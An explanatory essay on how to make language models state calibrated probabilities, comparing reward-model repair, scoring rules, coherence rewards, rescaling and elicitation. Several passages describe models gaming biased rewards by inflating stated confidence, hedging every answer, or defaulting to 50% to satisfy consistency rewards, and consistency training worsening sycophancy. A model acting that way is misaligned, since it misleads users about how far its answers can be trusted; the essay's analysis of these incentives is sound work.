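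Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to a question, each with a one-in-four chance of being unhedged. The answers are otherwise equally good, but the reward model scores unhedged ones slightly higher. The top-scoring answer will then be unhedged whenever at least one of the 16 is, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring quarter of a large collection of such answers as training data, nearly all will be unhedged, and a model trained on them will hardly ever hedge. Even a tiny bias has this effect, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. The effect is weaker with real answers, because they also differ in quality.

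A biased reward model can also spoil a better reward. Suppose a developer adds a Brier penalty based on known answers, but the reward model still gives a bonus of k × q for stating a probability of q. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the part of the expected reward that depends on q is

k × q − (p − q)²,

which is highest at q = p + k ÷ 2, or at 100% if that is lower. With k = 0.2, the model does best by stating 70% for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

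Correcting reward models also seems to take few resources. Leng and colleagues did not need reference answers to retrain their reward models, and Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty for hedging without retraining.

This case is weakest on whether changing the reward model changes the finished language model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with a reward model that was strongly biased against hedging, and the language model's stated confidence did not change. The repair also cannot help when a program marks the answers without a reward model, as in the mathematics training by Ma and colleagues, after which stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A developer can also remove the bonus k × q without repairing the reward model, by deleting the stated probability before passing the answer to the reward model, as PPO-C does, although words such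 as "definitely" would remain.

### What preferences can and can't teach

The answer a labeler prefers may not be the one that is true or better calibrated. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) blames overconfidence on this gap. According to the essay, labelers favour fluent, complete answers over "I don't know", so models learn to sound reliable whether or not they have grounds for what they write. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, but on this account RLHF gives truth no weight.

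The essay is a conceptual argument without new data, and this last claim is too strong. Labelers catch some errors, and the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested could often distinguish correct answers from wrong ones until the researchers added hedges to the correct ones.

DeVilling would keep the reward model but change the preferences it learns from, by training labelers to penalise unjustified claims and reward appropriate doubt. This could teach calibration if the labelers knew how often the model was right. Suppose a developer finds that 60% of a model's answers to some kind of question are correct, and labelers always prefer the stated probability closer to 60%. The reward model will then score 60% highest. But the developer had to check the answers to get that figure, and could have used the same checks directly in a scoring rule.

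The figure would also go out of date. Accuracy rose by 11 points during the training by Ma and colleagues, and a reward model trained beforehand would have kept rewarding the old figure. A score based on whether each new answer is correct adjusts as the language model improves.

The essay also recommends penalising overconfident claims even when they are correct. A proper scoring rule makes this unnecessary. If a model states 90% instead of 60% for answers with a 60% chance of being right, its Brier penalty is 0.15 lower when the answer is right but 0.45 higher when it is wrong, which makes the penalty 0.09 higher on average.

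DeVilling also objects to calibration itself. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but writes "The answer is X" every time. Its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet the reader sees no sign of doubt. The essay concludes that calibration metrics measure the wrong thing, but the example only shows that internal confidence is the wrong number to apply them to. The same metrics measure what the reader sees when applied to the probabilities that the model states in its answers.

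The verbal hedges that the essay prefers can be less informative than calibrated numbers. The essay holds that a forecaster who says "It might rain" respects the public's need for transparency more than one whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time. But people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, so the number seems more transparent.

DeVilling proposes dividing the average confidence of a model's wording by the average strength of its evidence, with 1 as the ideal. Overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel out in this ratio. If half of the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and evidence of 0.3, and the other half have a confidence of 0.3 and evidence of 0.9, both averages are 0.6 and the ratio is 1, even though no answer's confidence matches its evidence. DeVilling offers the ratio as a guiding principle and concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure the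 strength of the evidence.

A reward model also scores only one answer at a time, so it can't penalize a contradiction between two conversations, however good the preferences it was trained on. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many persistent faults of language models are contradictions of this kind, and that developers should therefore reward sets of related answers.

### Hedging everywhere, and what developers say they want

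Correcting the reward model can make the language model hedge too much. If the reward model gives a bonus for every hedge, whether the answer is right or wrong, the language model earns the most reward by hedging every answer, and its hedges then carry no information. A developer can detect this by measuring how often the model hedges its right answers and its wrong ones, before and after the correction. If both rates rise by the same amount, the model is hedging more without getting better at marking which answers are wrong. This check requires known answers, even when the correction itself does not.

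The companies say they don't want blanket hedging. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists calibration as part of honesty. Claude should avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", which rules out false modesty as well as overconfidence. The document also rejects "hedge-everything" help and says that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy violates honesty.

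OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). An update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

In an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the default to express uncertainty was easier to override than the default not to lie. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline-level default and "Do not lie" as a user-level one. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), context can change a guideline-level default, such as tone, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, such as truthfulness. Under those rules, a casual conversation could lead a model to express less doubt without the user asking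 it to.

Users also put pressure on developers. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would produce fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and said the update reflected user feedback. The announcement gives no figures for calibration, so outsiders can't tell whether the removed caveats were mostly on right or wrong answers.

These statements reveal little about training. Anthropic says that the constitution plays a crucial role in its training process. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that a user had earlier got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce such a document, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed its use in training. Outsiders can't tell from this whether any reward compares Claude's stated probabilities with outcomes. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately avoids tying it to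 training recipes. It lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among several behaviours that often need different techniques, but doesn't say which technique it uses for calibration.

### Forecasts with no outcome to learn from

A developer can use a scoring rule to correct the model's probabilities for one-off events. Some people object that these events have no correct probability to aim for, but the rule only requires their outcomes, such as whether a bill passes or fails. A Brier penalty averaged over thousands of different events still favours honest probabilities.

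The objection is stronger for events whose outcomes will be known too late to use in training, and for questions that nobody can settle, such as whether a war would have happened under a different president. In these cases, a reward model can reflect only what labelers believe. If the question is politically contested, "correcting" the language model would mean moving it towards the labelers' opinions.

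A developer can instead train the model on settled questions and hope that its calibration carries over to unsettled ones. RLCR's results suggest that it does so only partly, since calibration error was much higher on unfamiliar question sets. Coherence rewards can be applied directly to unsettled questions, but they can't show which of two contradictory answers is closer to the truth.

### Optimism and the lack of a neutral point

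Overconfidence is different from a directional distortion, which consistently raises the probabilities of one kind of outcome, such as good ones. To remove a directional distortion, a developer has to know what an undistorted answer would be. Comparing a question with its negation is not enough. Suppose a model's undistorted estimate of success is q. It adds an amount a to whatever event the question names, and it also adds an amount o to good outcomes and subtracts o from bad ones. Its answers are then

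P(success) = q + a + o

P(failure) = (1 − q) + a − o.

P(success) and P(failure) add up to 1 + 2a, which is why the Skew score in *OptimismBench* can't detect optimism, o. Averaging P(success) with 1 − P(failure) gives q + o, which removes a but not o. Measuring o requires actual outcomes or a question that supplies the right probability.

Correcting the reward model has the same problem. A developer could copy the method of Fein and colleagues, recording activations for optimistic and pessimistic forecasts and removing the average difference. The two kinds of forecast would then receive similar rewards on average, which is neutral only if both are right equally often. If a fifth of the startups in the examples succeed, the pessimistic forecasts should score higher, and the correction would remove a justified preference.

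### Caution in the advice and caution in the number

If a developer wants a model to be especially careful about some harms, the developer can make the model's advice more cautious without changing the probabilities the model states.

Suppose a combination of two drugs has a 2% chance of causing a serious reaction, and the reaction would be 100 times as bad for the patient as avoiding the combination. Avoiding it is then better whenever the probability of a reaction is above 1%, so the model can state 2% and still advise against the combination.

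If the model states 10% to make the patient careful, it misleads people in other circumstances. For a patient whose alternatives are worse, the harm from avoiding the combination might be 50. The threshold is then 5%, so this patient should take the drugs, since the true probability is 2%, but would refuse them if told 10%. A doctor who already applies a safety margin to such estimates would also unknowingly add a second one.

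Anthropic's constitution makes a similar separation, listing the probability of a harm and its severity as separate considerations when a request could lead to harm. It also allows Claude to withhold a number. A patient may want to explore a difficult diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed, and Claude may need to find out gently what the patient wants to know. The constitution's standard of calibration allows Claude to leave out the number but not to state a false one.

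Developers who worry more about overconfidence than underconfidence can also build that preference into a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues did by changing the weights on thresholds.

### Comparing the places to correct

| Method | Data it needs | What it can fix | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the reward model | Pairs of answers that differ in stated confidence or hedging | A general preference for confident answers | It doesn't measure how often the language model is right |
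| Rewarding with a scoring rule | Questions with answers that someone can check | Calibration and, to a lesser extent, discrimination | Calibration carries over poorly to other subjects, and badly chosen weights reward deliberate errors |
| Rewarding coherence | Sets of logically related questions | Contradictions, even on unsettled questions | The model can be consistently wrong or always noncommittal |
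| Rescaling after training | Stated probabilities and outcomes from the intended use | Steady overconfidence or underconfidence | It can't add discrimination or undo the effects of wording |
| Better elicitation | None to apply it, but known answers to test it | Skipped arithmetic and a tendency to agree with the question | The benefit varies between models and questions |

A scoring rule can replace the reward model only where someone can check whether the answers are correct. Many requests to a chatbot, such as one for a wedding speech, have no correct answer. A developer can combine the two by having the reward model score the answer with its stated probability removed, and the scoring rule score the probability. The reward model's score then doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the language model still does best by stating an honest one.

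### Coherence as a general training goal

Pres and colleagues describe coherence rewards in a general form. For two related prompts x₁ and x₂ with answers y₁ and y₂, a function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then maximises

ordinary objective + λ × average φ,

where λ sets the weight of consistency. The same form covers paraphrases, which should get the same answer, and sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to match the user's opinion.

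One could use a graded version for an event and its negation, φ = −(p + r − 1)², where p and r are the two stated probabilities. Every pair that adds up to 100% gets the maximum score, so a model that always states 50% does as well as a perfect forecaster. Pres and colleagues warn that a model can avoid contradicting itself in this kind of way, by being too conservative to be useful. They therefore recommend combining consistency with ordinary rewards or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point.

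The choice of the other reward matters. A Brier penalty based on outcomes doesn't conflict with φ, because the true probabilities of an event and its negation also add up to 100%. A reward model that favours high numbers does conflict with it. If each stated probability earns a bonus of k times its value, the total reward is highest when

p + r = 1 + k ÷ (2λ).

With k = 0.2 and λ = 1, the two probabilities should add up to 110%. Raising λ brings the sum closer to 100%, but this reward does not depend on whether either probability fits the facts.

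Pres and colleagues treat calibration as agreement between a model's description of itself and its behaviour. The model states how likely it is to answer a question correctly, and a proper scoring rule compares this with the share of its sampled answers that are right. They do not claim that consistency can replace known answers, and they point out that the model can't work out that share by itself, so someone has to supply the correct answers.

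They suggest using language models to write the sets of related questions and to judge whether the answers agree, since spotting a contradiction is easier than writing a consistent answer. But they acknowledge that if the judge is a reward model trained on human feedback, its faults will carry over. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for such tests. They think developers should target particular inconsistencies, and they don't ask for perfectly consistent models.

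### Rescaling after training

One way to rescale stated probabilities is Platt scaling, which did better than the internal changes that Zhao and colleagues tried. In one common form, the corrected probability is

σ(a × log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b),

where p is the stated probability, σ is the sigmoid function, and a developer chooses a and b to fit answers that someone has checked. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.7, for example, 50% becomes 33%, 70% becomes 43%, 90% becomes 60% and 99% becomes 83%. A stated 100% would stay at 100%, because its log-odds are infinite, so the developer first has to replace it with something like 99.5%.

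AUC stays the same as long as a is positive. If the stated probabilities contain no information about which answers are right, the best fit has a = 0, and the corrected probability for every answer is the model's overall accuracy.

Rescaling doesn't require access to a model's internals, so a hospital that buys the use of a model could fit a curve using its own questions. Correcting each stated value separately takes far more data than fitting a curve with two parameters. Estimating an accuracy of about 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 checked answers, and a developer would need that many for each value in each subject.

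A single correction curve can't repair contradictions between a model's stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives one bill a 70% chance of passing and a 45% chance of failing, and gives another bill 70% and 35%. To make both pairs add up to 100%, the curve would have to convert 45% and 35% into the same number, which would remove a difference that might be informative.

The curve may also stop fitting when the subject or the model changes. OpenAI lists two updates to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, 13 days apart, and each could have changed how often answers stated with 90% confidence were correct. Rescaling is also awkward in running text, because replacing "90%" with "60%" doesn't change a later sentence that tells the reader not to bother with a second opinion.

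### Better elicitation

Changing the question is the easiest correction to try, because it requires no training. A program could ask about an event and its negation in separate requests and show the user the average of the two implied probabilities of the event. This cancels out any tendency to agree with the question, but not optimism, and it doubles the number of requests.

The effects of other changes depend heavily on the task. In the problems that Jhang tested, having the models do the arithmetic first eliminated the effect of wording, while asking for weighted estimates made some errors worse. A developer therefore has to test each procedure on the model and the kind of question it is meant for. Elicitation also doesn't improve probabilities that a model volunteers in the middle of an answer, because no question asked for them that a program could rephrase.
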